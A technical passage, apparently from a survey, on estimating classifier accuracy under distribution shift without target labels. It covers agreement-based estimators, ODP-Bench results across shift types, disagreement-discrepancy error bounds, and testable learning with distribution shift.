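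On 1,560 questions, combining the models with these agreement-based weights gave the right answer 76.9% of the time. A simple majority vote scored 63.0% and the best single model 75.0%. Weights computed from labeled questions scored 76.2%, and the difference between the two kinds of weights was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for refitting.

The method assigned its chosen answers an average probability of 99.1%, which was 22 points too high as an estimate of accuracy. Rozza and colleagues found that the models shared wrong answers more often than independence predicts, and they advise recalibrating the probabilities before use. The method also treats the eight answers sampled from each model as independent evidence. With four options, one answer from a model that is 75% reliable multiplies the odds of that option over any other by nine. Eight identical answers multiply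 the odds by 9⁸, about 43 million, even though a model with a fixed misconception will repeat it.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) uses a simpler rule for matching records between databases. Four scoring methods each pick the most likely match, and each method's weight is the square of how often its pick agrees with the consensus. A method that agrees 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.81, and one that agrees 30% of the time gets 0.09. The rule works well against a method whose scores are close to random, such as spelling comparison between Arabic and English names. It offers less protection when two methods make the same mistake, because each then raises the other's weight.

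### Measuring shared error on source data

Before relying on agreement, an evaluator can count shared errors on labeled source data that none of the models trained on. Suppose two models are each wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 validation inputs. They are both wrong on 700 of the inputs and give the same wrong answer on 560. Their disagreement rate is 10% + 10% − 7% − 5.6% = 7.4%, so each model's 10% error rate is 1.35 times the disagreement rate. If they disagree on 20% of target inputs, the corrected error estimate is 27%.

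The counts need to be large enough to estimate the correction precisely. With 1,000 validation inputs and a 5% error rate, two models might disagree on only 30 inputs. That count has a standard error of about 5, so the correction is uncertain by roughly a fifth.

When there are several models to choose from, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, provide a way to compare pairs. They divide the number of identical wrong answers by the number of inputs on which at least one model is wrong, then correct for chance:

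κ = (observed rate − expected rate)/(1 − expected rate).

In the example, the observed rate is 560/1,300, or 0.43. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 5.3% of the inputs where at least one is. Assuming that two wrong answers from other models match half of the time on these questions, the expected rate is 0.026 and κ is 0.42. A κ of zero means that a pair shares no more wrong answers than expected by chance. The correction removes the effect of wrong options that most models tend to choose, so κ helps to find unrelated pairs, but the error estimate requires the uncorrected counts.

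Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to detect shared errors without labels. They compressed pairs of open-ended responses from 38 language models and measured how much space was saved by compressing the two texts together, after adjusting for how often each character occurs. Model pairs whose responses had less in common by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relation was weak, with an average partial rank correlation of −0.22. Mean κ fell from 0.17 for the most similar group of pairs to 0.09 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors on average than chance predicts.

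The correction from source data assumes that the models share the same proportion of their mistakes on the target as on the source. If r rose from 70% to 85% in the example, a disagreement rate of 20% would mean an error of 43% instead of 27%. An evaluator with data from several source hospitals can test this assumption by leaving out each hospital in turn, training the models on the others, and measuring error and disagreement at the one left out. If the ratio of error to disagreement varies from 1.3 to 2.1 between hospitals, a target disagreement of 20% suggests an error between 26% and 42%. The true error could still fall outside that range if the new hospital uses a stain that causes errors in every model built on the same pretrained network.

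## Choosing a method by type of shift

Researchers who propose an estimator usually test it on their own choice of models and datasets, which makes the results hard to compare. In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues ran ten methods on the same models and datasets. Most methods ranked models well on artificially corrupted images, but many failed when a spurious feature stopped matching the label, and some then ranked the models in reverse.

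### Ten methods on 29 datasets

ODP-Bench contains 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets, 27 of images and two of text. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. They call a method effective on a dataset if this correlation exceeds 0.7. Some earlier studies compared only models with the same architecture and mostly reported correlations above 0.95. Yu and colleagues compared models across architectures, which is harder but closer to the choice a user faces.

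Agreement-on-the-line was effective on 20 datasets, ATC on 19 and COTT, the thresholded transport method, on 18. Neighborhood invariance was effective on 15 of the 27 image datasets, and Yu and colleagues did not run it on text. None of the other six methods was effective on more than seven. Here are the rank correlations of the four best methods on one dataset for each kind of change:

| What changed | Target data | ATC | Agreement | Neighborhood invariance | COTT |
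|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption | CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Background | NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Image style | PACS | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Data collection | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Year and region | fMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Laboratory batch | RxRx1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.54 | 0.98 |
| Group mentioned in a comment | CivilComments | 0.81 | 0.82 | not run | 0.54 |
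| Camera location | iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Hospital | Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Sex of blond people | CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |

Nine of the ten methods were effective on corrupted CIFAR-10, corrupted CIFAR-100 and NICO++. None was effective on CelebA, iWildCam or TerraInc. The last two are collections of wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

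Several correlations were strongly negative, so a user who picked the highest-scoring model in those cases would tend to get one of the worst. On Waterbirds, which pairs birds with land or water backgrounds, the correlation was −0.88 for COTT and −0.96 for COT, the version without a threshold. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, it was −0.85 for COTT, −0.79 for neighborhood invariance and −0.53 for agreement. ATC's lowest correlation on any dataset was −0.10, so it was sometimes uninformative but never strongly misleading.

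Neighborhood invariance ranked models in reverse on all three biomedical image collections (RxRx1, Camelyon17 and CheXpert). Edits that preserve the class of an ordinary photograph may remove important details from a cell image or an X-ray. Agreement also correlated negatively with accuracy on Camelyon17, but this may reflect the inverse trends that Teney and colleagues found there. ALine-S ranks models in reverse under such trends.

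The size of the visual change does not explain which datasets are hard. In NICO++, objects appear against very different backgrounds, but almost every method ranks models well on it. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the dataset has mostly covariate shift and little concept shift.

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye and colleagues divide shifts into diversity shift and correlation shift. According to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), diversity shift brings in inputs from regions that the training data didn't cover, while correlation shift alters or reverses a spurious correlation. Unfamiliar inputs may lower a model's confidence, which the estimators can detect, but when a spurious correlation reverses, the individual inputs can look as familiar as before.

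### Why spurious features break the estimators

CelebA shows how a reversed correlation makes the estimates wrong. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that the data is 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. A classifier that ignored hair and called every man "not blond" would be right on about 98% of men. It could therefore predict this with 98% confidence and still be calibrated on source data.

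Yu and colleagues use 180 photographs of blond men as the target. The classifier just described would still be 98% confident on them, but its accuracy would be zero. The other kinds of evidence fail for similar reasons. Erasing part of a photograph often leaves the man recognizable, so the prediction stays the same and neighborhood invariance is high. Models trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcut and agree with each other.

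*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* adds an outside model to avoid inheriting the classifier's biases. On CelebA, this would help only if the outside model didn't also associate blond hair with women.

COT and COTT have a further problem here. They assume the source's class frequencies, with only 15% of people blond, but every target photograph shows a blond person. Suppose a fully confident model correctly labels a share a of the target photographs as blond, with a above 15%. COT counts everything beyond the expected 15% as a mistake, so its estimate is

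estimated accuracy = 115% − a.

A model with 40% accuracy gets an estimate of 75%, while one with 60% accuracy gets 55%. This reversal fits COT's rank correlation of −0.92 on CelebA. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that testing COT and COTT here may be unfair, but include the results to show where the methods stop working.

A control experiment tested whether the other methods also fail because the target contains a single class. Yu and colleagues went back to PACS and ranked models on one category at a time. These subsets also contain a single class, but no strong spurious feature separates them from the rest. They used five methods that do not need a variety of classes: ATC, the difference of confidences, neighborhood invariance, MaNo and agreement. The average rank correlations of these five methods were:

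| Target data | Average of the five methods |
|---|---|
| PACS, all categories | 0.72 |
| PACS, one category at a time | 0.73 |
| Waterbirds | 0.29 |
| CelebA | 0.28 |
| CheXpert | −0.50 |

A single-class target alone is therefore not enough to make these five methods fail. Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures. The evidence supports this, but PACS also differs from the other three datasets in its number of classes and its kind of shift. A cleaner test would use one dataset and vary only how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label.

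These targets are also extreme, because each contains only the group on which models do worst. A milder subpopulation shift would only change the groups' shares. If a model is right on 40% of blond men and 96% of everyone else, its accuracy falls only from 95.4% to 90.4% when blond men go from 1% to 10% of the data. An estimator that fails on blond men alone may still be useful under such a shift.

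### Pretraining, architecture and severity

How a model was trained also affects how well the estimators rank it. On PACS, Yu and colleagues compared three kinds of pretraining: supervised, which uses class labels; MoCo, which learns to match altered copies of the same image; and CLIP, which matches images to captions. ATC, neighborhood invariance and COTT had higher rank correlations with MoCo than with supervised pretraining, and higher still with CLIP. Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining without class labels makes models less overconfident. Agreement had its highest rank correlation with supervised pretraining.

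Yu and colleagues also compared two architectures on PACS, ResNet-50 and the larger vision transformer ViT-B/16. Most methods ranked the transformers less accurately than the ResNets, but ATC ranked them more accurately. They infer that larger models are generally harder to evaluate, but the comparison cannot establish this because the two architectures differ in design as well as size. The result is still a reason to try ATC first on transformers.

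Training methods meant to make models robust to shift raised the average correlation on PACS slightly, from 0.55 to between 0.57 and 0.62, but some individual changes were much larger. COTT's correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.83 with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images.

For a given kind of shift, severity affects how well a method works. Neighborhood invariance ranked models less accurately as corruption got stronger on the corrupted versions of ImageNet and the smaller TinyImageNet. The main results for these two datasets use only the strongest of five corruption levels, so they may understate how well the methods work on mild corruption. Severity is less useful for predicting performance across different kinds of shift, since many methods also did well on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects from unusual angles.

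### What the rankings leave out

ODP-Bench tests how well methods rank models, while Garg and colleagues tested how closely ATC estimates a single model's accuracy. A method can do well at one task and poorly at the other. On CivilComments, the difference of confidences estimated accuracy to within 1.0 point on average in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but its rank correlation in ODP-Bench was −0.10. On RxRx1, ATC ranked models almost perfectly in ODP-Bench, but its estimates in Lu and colleagues' experiments were off by about 6.5 points. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is approximate.

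The results also depend on which models are in the pool. Deng and colleagues ranked other sets of models on some of the same datasets:

| Target data | Method | ODP-Bench | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | ATC | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| iWildCam | Nuclear norm | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| iWildCam | MaNo | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Camelyon17 | ATC | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Camelyon17 | Nuclear norm | 0.63 | 0.77 |
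| Camelyon17 | COT | 0.80 | 0.68 |

On iWildCam, ODP-Bench found no effective method, but eight of the twelve scores in Deng and colleagues' study exceeded 0.7. Deng and colleagues measured macro F1 instead of accuracy, and their 66 models differed in learning rate as well as architecture. Varying the learning rate probably produces some poor models, which are easy to tell from good ones. On Camelyon17, both studies found that ATC ranked models badly and that methods that also use the spread of predictions did much better. That advantage may depend on the dataset's balanced classes. When Deng and colleagues made the classes in corrupted ImageNet unbalanced, scores based on spread became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common.

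The results on the three subpopulation datasets come from few independent comparisons. Each dataset has 30 models, which combine two architectures, three kinds of pretraining and five random seeds. If models that differ only in seed behave alike, the ranking effectively compares six configurations. A rank correlation across six independent points must reach about 0.89 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation of 0.83 for difference of confidences on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that the method works there, while COT's −0.96 is hard to attribute to chance.

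Yu and colleagues also preferred rank correlation to R² because a few outliers can produce a high R² and a curved relation lowers it. On real photographs in OfficeHome, a collection of household and office objects, MaNo had an R² of 0.91 but a rank correlation of 0.48. The high R² came from a few models with accuracy below 40%. On product photographs, a score that measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in feature space had an R² of 0.48 but a rank correlation of 0.79, because the relation was curved.

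Rank correlation counts mistakes among bad models as much as mistakes among good ones, so Yu and colleagues suggest also checking the models that a method ranks highest. For two target backgrounds in NICO++, ATC's correlation was 0.95 across all models but only 0.46 among its top ten. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier model misclassified them, nine of MaNo's top eleven models were among the actual best eleven, although its overall correlation was only 0.42 in that analysis and 0.21 in the main results.

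The poor results of one method, meta-distribution energy (MDE), may partly reflect a sign convention. An input's energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(zᵢ) over its raw scores, so large raw scores mean low energy. For n inputs with energies E₁ to Eₙ,

MDE = log(exp(E₁) + … + exp(Eₙ)) − average energy.

Adding the same amount to every energy leaves MDE unchanged, so for a fixed number of inputs it measures how much the energies vary.

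*Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports average rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 for MDE when single models are tested on many datasets. Yet the paper's theorem links higher MDE to higher loss, which would normally mean lower accuracy. In ODP-Bench, MDE's correlation is negative on 23 of the 29 datasets. Reversing its sign would make it effective on five of the datasets, and all ten methods would then be effective on corrupted CIFAR data. The sign is probably not the only problem. Doubling all of a model's raw scores changes its MDE but not its predictions, so MDE can differ between architectures for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

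ODP-Bench leaves out methods that require additional training, including rotation prediction. Its rankings therefore cannot show whether such methods are worth their cost.

### A decision table

No estimator in ODP-Bench is a safe first choice when a known spurious feature may change. If the source data are annotated with that feature, evaluators can measure accuracy separately for each group. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) calls a large drop from average accuracy to worst-group accuracy a strong indicator that a model relies on spurious correlations. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 photographs. If 1% of them show blond men, that group has about 200 photographs, enough to measure an accuracy of 50% with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

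If only the group frequencies change, target accuracy cannot fall below the worst group's accuracy. Calculating that accuracy exactly requires each group's share of the target data. Unlabeled photographs may be enough to count the men, but counting the blond men requires the hair-color labels.

The table below combines these results with those for the individual methods. Its first choices are starting points, and users should test them on a labeled source site or time period held out from training.

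| Shift and available models | First choice | Warning sign | Give no estimate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, noise or other corruption; one model | ATC, or COTT if class frequencies are stable | The two methods give very different estimates | Both fail on source data corrupted in a similar way |
| New backgrounds, re-collected data or later years; one model | ATC | Predictions shift toward a few classes | A feature that the model relies on may have changed its relation to the label |
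| Any of the above; many separately trained networks | ALine-D | R² of the agreement line is below 0.95 | The agreement points show no clear line |
| New subtypes of known classes; one model | COTT | Some classes had few subtypes in training | Class frequencies may have changed, or an error of 10 points would alter the decision |
| Class frequencies only; one model | Confusion-matrix estimate | Small changes in the predictions move the estimate a lot | The inputs within each class also changed |
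| Frequencies of a few recorded features; one model | Importance weighting | The effective sample size is small | The target has inputs that the source lacks |
| Known groups and a spurious feature; one model | Accuracy of each group on labeled source data | Worst-group accuracy is far below average | The target's group shares are unknown; report the worst-group accuracy instead |
| New hospital or camera site, with several labeled source sites | The method with the lowest error when each source site is left out in turn | Its error varies widely between sites | It badly overestimates accuracy at any of those sites |
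| New labeling rules; any models | None | Different annotators or a different grading scale | Always, until someone labels target data |

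## Bounding the error by worst-case disagreement

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use may prefer an upper bound on its error to an estimate that could be wrong in either direction. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compute such a bound from the same data as the other methods. They train a second classifier to agree with the model on the source data but disagree with it as much as possible on the target data, and treat its predictions as a worst-case labeling of the target data.

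### Disagreement discrepancy

The disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers h and h′ is

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement rate on target data − disagreement rate on source data.

ALine also compares agreement on the two distributions, but it uses classifiers that someone trained for the task. Here the second classifier, called the critic, has the sole purpose of making the discrepancy large. The procedure is:

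1. Run the model on source and target inputs and save either its internal features or its raw class scores.
2. Train a linear classifier on these to predict the model's class on source inputs and any other class on target inputs.
3. Repeat with several starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Add the critic's discrepancy and a sampling term to the model's source error.

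With n_S labeled source examples and n_T target inputs held out from the critic's training, the bound is

target error ≤ source error + Δ(model, critic) + √((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ)/(2 n_S n_T)),

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the assumption described below is true.

Suppose a tumor classifier has a source error of 4%. The best critic disagrees with it on 3% of source patches and 31% of target patches, so the discrepancy is 28 points. With 10,000 held-out patches from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is 3.4 points. The error at the new hospital is then at most 4 + 28 + 3.4 = 35.4%, so the accuracy is at least 64.6%.

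### Where the bound comes from

A model's error is its rate of disagreement with the true labels. If y* is the function that gives every input its correct label, then

target error = source error + Δ(model, y*).

This only restates the definition, and Δ(model, y*) is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that it is no larger than the critic's discrepancy, because the critic is trained to produce labels that make this particular model fail, while the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. If the tumor classifier's true target error is 30%, the true labeling has a discrepancy of 26 points, below the critic's 28, so the assumption holds.

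The last term covers the chance that the held-out samples are unrepresentative. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its expected value. Each source example can raise or lower the total by 1/n_S, a range of 2/n_S, while each target example adds either 0 or 1/n_T. The formula squares these ranges, so the 2 in the source range becomes the factor of 4.

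The bound is useful only if the critic is restricted. A critic free to memorize which patches came from which hospital could agree with the model on every source patch and disagree on every target patch, and the bound would always exceed 100%. Linear critics usually can't do this. But the true labeling may not be linear in the model's features either, so the model's error could rise more from source to target than its disagreement with any linear critic does. Unlabeled data cannot rule this out, which is why the paper's title describes the bound as "almost" provable.

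Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the risk is small. If every reasonably simple labeling that fits the source data implies a low target error, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true labeling. They point out that their assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from the sampling terms. The theorem therefore adds little evidence that the bound is true, but it does give a condition concrete enough to predict some failures. Older bounds, which cover a whole class of classifiers at once, are usually too loose to be useful.

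### How often the bound held

The experiments covered eleven image datasets, including Camelyon17, satellite photographs and the four BREEDS collections. Some models trained only on source data, and others also adapted to the unlabeled target data. The table leaves out one group of adapted models, discussed below. An estimate "held" if the true error was no higher than the estimated error, and the last column gives the average overestimate of accuracy in the cases where it did not:

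| Method | MAE (points) | Held | Overestimate when it failed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Bound, critic on raw scores | 15.0 | 99% | 0.1 |
| The same without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

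ATC overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, whereas an estimator with errors equally likely in either direction would do so about half of the time. The overestimates of all four estimators tended to grow as the true error rose. The bound almost never failed, but it was off by more than twice as much on average. Much of that looseness comes from small samples. Some BREEDS targets had only 68 test images, which makes the sampling term alone at least 18 points at δ = 0.01, regardless of the number of source examples.

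A simpler way to get a cautious estimate is to subtract a safety margin from ATC's estimate. For each of eleven datasets, Rosenfeld and Garg set the margin on the other ten and tested it on the one left out. With a margin meant to prevent overestimates 95% of the time, ATC did so in 94.4% of cases and had the same MAE as the raw-score bound, 15.0 points. When it failed, it overestimated accuracy by 8.8 points on average. Aiming for 99% prevented overestimates in 97.8% of cases but roughly doubled the MAE, to 30.9 points. If an occasional large overestimate is acceptable, ATC with a margin is a reasonable substitute that needs no critic.

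As Rosenfeld and Garg expected, the bound was less reliable for models trained with domain-adversarial methods. These methods adapt a model by making its source and target features hard to tell apart. A critic with discrepancy Δ can tell them apart with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2 by guessing "target" wherever it disagrees with the model. If no such rule does better than 55%, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10 points, whatever the true error is. The raw-score bound held in only 75% of these cases, and when it failed, it overestimated accuracy by an average of 5.3 points. The feature-based bound still held in all of them, while ATC held in 18%.

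### When source and target overlap

If the same kind of input occurs in both the source and target distributions, training pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree with the model on it. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) argue that this conflict makes training unstable and the critic more pessimistic than necessary. They train another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then give target inputs that resemble source data less weight in the critic's disagreement loss. They report tighter bounds that remained reliable across several datasets and training methods.

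This further assumes that, within the overlap, the model's errors contribute no more to its target error than to its source error. A subpopulation shift can violate this assumption. In the earlier example of a common and a rare cancer subtype, both occur in the source data, so all the target data lie in the overlap. If the rare subtype goes from 5% of the data to half, the error in the overlap rises from about 5% to 21.5%. A strict version of the method would ignore disagreement on all the target patches and give a result little higher than the source error. In practice, Mishra and Liu use less strict weights. With equal numbers of source and target patches, a good domain classifier would give rare-subtype patches a weight of about 0.91, so training would still strongly push the critic to disagree on them.

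### A critic that is too weak

If the critic misses the worst labeling, the bound comes out too low. Suppose training in the tumor example had found only a critic that disagrees on 3% of source patches and 20% of target patches. The bound would be 4 + 17 + 3.4 = 24.4%, which is tighter than 35.4% but wrong, since the true error is 30%.

Training can fail in this way because it does not maximize the discrepancy directly. Counting disagreements gives a step function with no useful gradient, so training minimizes a smooth substitute (a surrogate loss). A surrogate is Bayes consistent if, with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic, bringing the surrogate arbitrarily close to its minimum also brings the discrepancy arbitrarily close to its maximum. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two existing surrogates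 are not Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes: Rosenfeld and Garg's, and one from Ginsberg and colleagues' work on detecting harmful shifts.

The mistake occurs on inputs somewhat more common at the target than at the source. An ideal critic disagrees with the model on every such input, because each one adds more to target disagreement than to source disagreement. For K classes, the critic that minimizes Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate disagrees only if the input is more than (2K − 2)/K times as common at the target. For Ginsberg and colleagues' surrogate, the factor is K − 1. With ten classes, these thresholds are 1.8 and 9. Suppose a group of inputs makes up 20% of the source and 30% of the target. Disagreeing on the whole group would add 10 points to the discrepancy, but a critic that minimizes either surrogate agrees with the model there, so its discrepancy is 10 points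 lower. With two classes, both thresholds equal 1, so the problem does not affect a two-class tumor classifier.

Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the score of the model's class with the average score of the other classes, although a single higher score is enough to change the prediction. Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that depends only on p, the probability that the critic gives to the model's class:

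disagreement loss = −log(1 − p).

On source inputs they keep the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p. They state that the combination is Bayes consistent for any number of classes, but the proof assumes the critic predicts the model's class only when p is above one half, which is guaranteed only with two classes. In the example above, the loss is lowest at p = 20/(20 + 30) = 0.4. If the critic puts the remaining 0.6 on one other class, it correctly disagrees with the model. If it spreads the 0.6 evenly over nine classes, each gets less than 0.07 and the critic still predicts the model's class. Minimizing the new loss therefore does not guarantee the correct disagreement. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever p is below one half would fix this problem.

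### Results with the new loss

Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. Among domain-adversarial models, it reduced the number of failed bounds from 13 to 6. With either loss, the bounds still failed more often than δ allows when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found failure rates at or below δ, but they left domain-adversarial models out of that test, which may explain the difference.

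In a harder test, Marchant and colleagues altered target images to raise the model's error while keeping the bound low. They changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, in up to half of the images. This attack uses the true labels and the critic's own training procedure, so natural shifts should rarely be as bad. Here are results for a CIFAR-10 model, in percent:

| Target data | Images altered | True error | Bound, Ginsberg's loss | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, new loss |
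|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | none | 9.3 | 14.9 | 19.4 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | half | 35.7 | 15.4 | 20.2 | 28.5 |
| Frost | none | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.5 | 56.7 |
| Frost | half | 35.7 | 14.5 | 27.0 | 51.9 |
| Pixelation | none | 32.0 | 28.1 | 47.9 | 76.9 |
| Pixelation | half | 48.9 | 21.2 | 43.9 | 65.3 |

With half of the images altered, the bound from Rosenfeld and Garg's loss failed on all three datasets, and the bound from the new loss failed on one. Each row comes from a single run, and Marchant and colleagues warn against reading much into individual rows. However, the pattern was similar across all eight datasets they attacked. The new loss had the fewest violations at every level of attack, and it always gave the largest discrepancy when half of the images were altered. All the bounds became less reliable as the share of altered images grew.

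The extra safety makes the bound looser. On the three unaltered datasets in the table, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss already gave valid bounds that averaged 12 points above the true error, compared with 35 points for the new loss. Marchant and colleagues suggest that better discrepancy estimates could tighten the bound, but for a given model and dataset, a larger discrepancy always raises it.

### What can be checked without labels

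An evaluator can compare critics without target labels, because the discrepancy depends only on predictions. The critic with the larger discrepancy gives the safer bound. Rosenfeld and Garg suggest training critics with different losses, then using one part of the held-out data to choose among them and the rest to compute the bound. Comparing the raw-score bound with the feature-based one is also worthwhile, especially if the model's supplier used domain-adversarial training.

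The critic's progress during training is another sign of whether the bound is valid. As Rosenfeld and Garg gave the critic fewer of the main directions in which the features vary, the bound got lower and eventually failed on many shifts. Around that point, the critic's agreement with the model on source data rose more slowly and less steadily. They summarize this pattern in a validity score, which divides the highest agreement reached by the sum of the agreement after the first pass through the data and the sizes of all changes up to the peak. If agreement goes from 60% to 80%, down to 70% and up to 90%, the score is 90/(60 + 20 + 10 + 20), or 0.82. A steady climb scores 1 however slow it is, so the score measures only unsteadiness. It correlated roughly with how far the bound exceeded the true error, so it can serve as a warning but not as proof that the bound is valid.

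Confirming the main assumption requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg tested the assumption on shifts with at least 500 labeled target examples, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of error. They confirmed it for 55.7% of the shifts with feature-based critics and 25.7% with raw-score critics, and the remaining cases were undecided. Anyone with that many labels could measure the model's error directly, so the test is mainly useful for judging whether to trust the method on later shifts.

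The critic cannot detect some failures. In the earlier stain example, the new stain reverses a color cue, and the model confidently mislabels every patch. If the raw scores have the same distribution at both hospitals, every critic that takes only those scores as input has a discrepancy of zero. The bound is then the source error plus the sampling term, although the true error is 100%. A feature-based critic could do better if the features still encode the new stain.

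Concept shift causes a similar problem, because the derivation assumes the same labeling function for both distributions. Mishra and Liu allow for changes in labeling by adding a term λ to the bound. This term is the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier in the critic's class can achieve. If two hospitals have identical patches but their pathologists disagree on a tenth of them, λ is at least 10 points. The critic's discrepancy is zero because the patches are identical, and computing λ requires labels from the new hospital.

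## Accept-or-reject guarantees compared with estimates

The critic-based bound holds only if training finds a bad enough critic, and the evaluator has no proof that it did. All known exact methods for finding the worst critic take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) avoids this search by allowing the learning algorithm to return no answer. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defined the task and gave the first efficient algorithms for it.

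### Soundness and completeness

The algorithm, called the learner, receives labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs. It chooses from a fixed class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and usually assumes a known source distribution, such as a Gaussian. It either rejects the target data or accepts them and outputs a classifier. The user sets an error limit ε and a failure probability δ, and the learner must meet two conditions.

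Soundness means that if the learner accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the target distribution. Completeness means that if the target inputs follow the source distribution, the learner accepts. Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. A useful learner must meet both conditions, since always rejecting is enough for soundness and always accepting is enough for completeness.

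In the basic version, both conditions depend on the assumption that one classifier in the class correctly labels every input in both the source and target data. This assumption is stronger than covariate shift, which allows a labeling rule of any complexity. The target inputs can come from any distribution. TDS learning is consistent with Garg and colleagues' identifiability result because it restricts the labels and can reject when that restriction leaves the target labels too uncertain.

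Unlike the methods covered so far, a TDS learner trains its own classifier, so a hospital can't use one to accept or reject a model it has already bought.

### The disagreement-region algorithm

The simplest TDS learner looks for target inputs whose labels the source data leave in doubt:

1. Choose a closeness ε′ small enough that the region found in step 3 will contain less than ε/2 of the source distribution.
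2. Fit a classifier to enough labeled source data that, with high probability, it differs from the correct classifier on at most a fraction ε′ of the source distribution.
3. Consider every classifier in the class that differs from the fitted one on at most a fraction ε′ of the source distribution. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two of these classifiers give different labels.
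4. Reject if more than ε/2 of the target inputs lie in the disagreement region.
5. Otherwise accept, and output the fitted classifier.

Suppose each input x is a number between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled blood measurement, and the source inputs are spread evenly over this range. The class consists of all rules of the form "predict disease if x is above t". The error limit is 0.1, the closeness is 0.02, and the learned threshold is 0.5.

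Two thresholds disagree only on the inputs between them, so for thresholds within 0.02 of the learned one, the disagreement region is [0.48, 0.52], which contains 4% of the source distribution. The learner rejects if more than 5% of the target inputs fall in this region. About 300 labeled examples are enough for step 2, because the learned threshold can be off by more than 0.02 only if the 0.02-wide interval on one side of the true threshold contains no training example, which has probability below 0.5%.

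Now suppose all the target inputs lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Any test for shift would detect this extreme shift from a handful of inputs. The learner still accepts, because none of the target inputs are in the disagreement region. Every threshold between 0.48 and 0.52 predicts disease for all of them, so the learner's error is zero wherever in that range the true threshold lies.

A much smaller shift can lead to rejection. Suppose 20% of the target inputs are spread evenly over [0.48, 0.52]. The learner rejects, but if the true threshold is 0.505, the learned one is wrong only on inputs between 0.5 and 0.505, which make up 2.5% of the target. A rejection therefore means only that the source data can't rule out an error above the limit, and the actual error may still be low.

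Soundness holds because, with high probability, the correct classifier is one of those considered in step 3. It therefore gives the same labels as the fitted classifier outside the region, so all of the fitted classifier's mistakes fall inside the region. If the learner accepts, the region holds at most 5% of the target sample, and the remaining 5 percentage points of the error limit allow for the difference between the sample and the full target distribution.

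Completeness requires the learner to accept a fresh sample from the source with high probability. About 4% of such a sample falls in the region, and the learner rejects if more than 5% does. Exceeding that limit would take a five-standard-deviation fluctuation with 10,000 inputs, but would happen about one time in twenty with 1,000. Klivans and colleagues let the region contain up to ε/2 of the source distribution, which is the same as the rejection limit. A region of exactly that size would make the learner reject about half of all source samples, so their completeness proof has a small gap, which the stricter condition in step 1 closes.

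Two training runs can make the same mistake, but the disagreement region is defined using every classifier close enough to the fitted one, including the correct classifier if the assumption holds. Checking all these classifiers is easy for thresholds but usually infeasible for larger classes.

### From one feature to many

A halfspace is a linear classifier that predicts class 1 if a weighted sum of the features is above a cutoff. When the cutoff is zero, the disagreement region is a thin wedge around the decision boundary. For this case, with Gaussian source data, Klivans and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of features.

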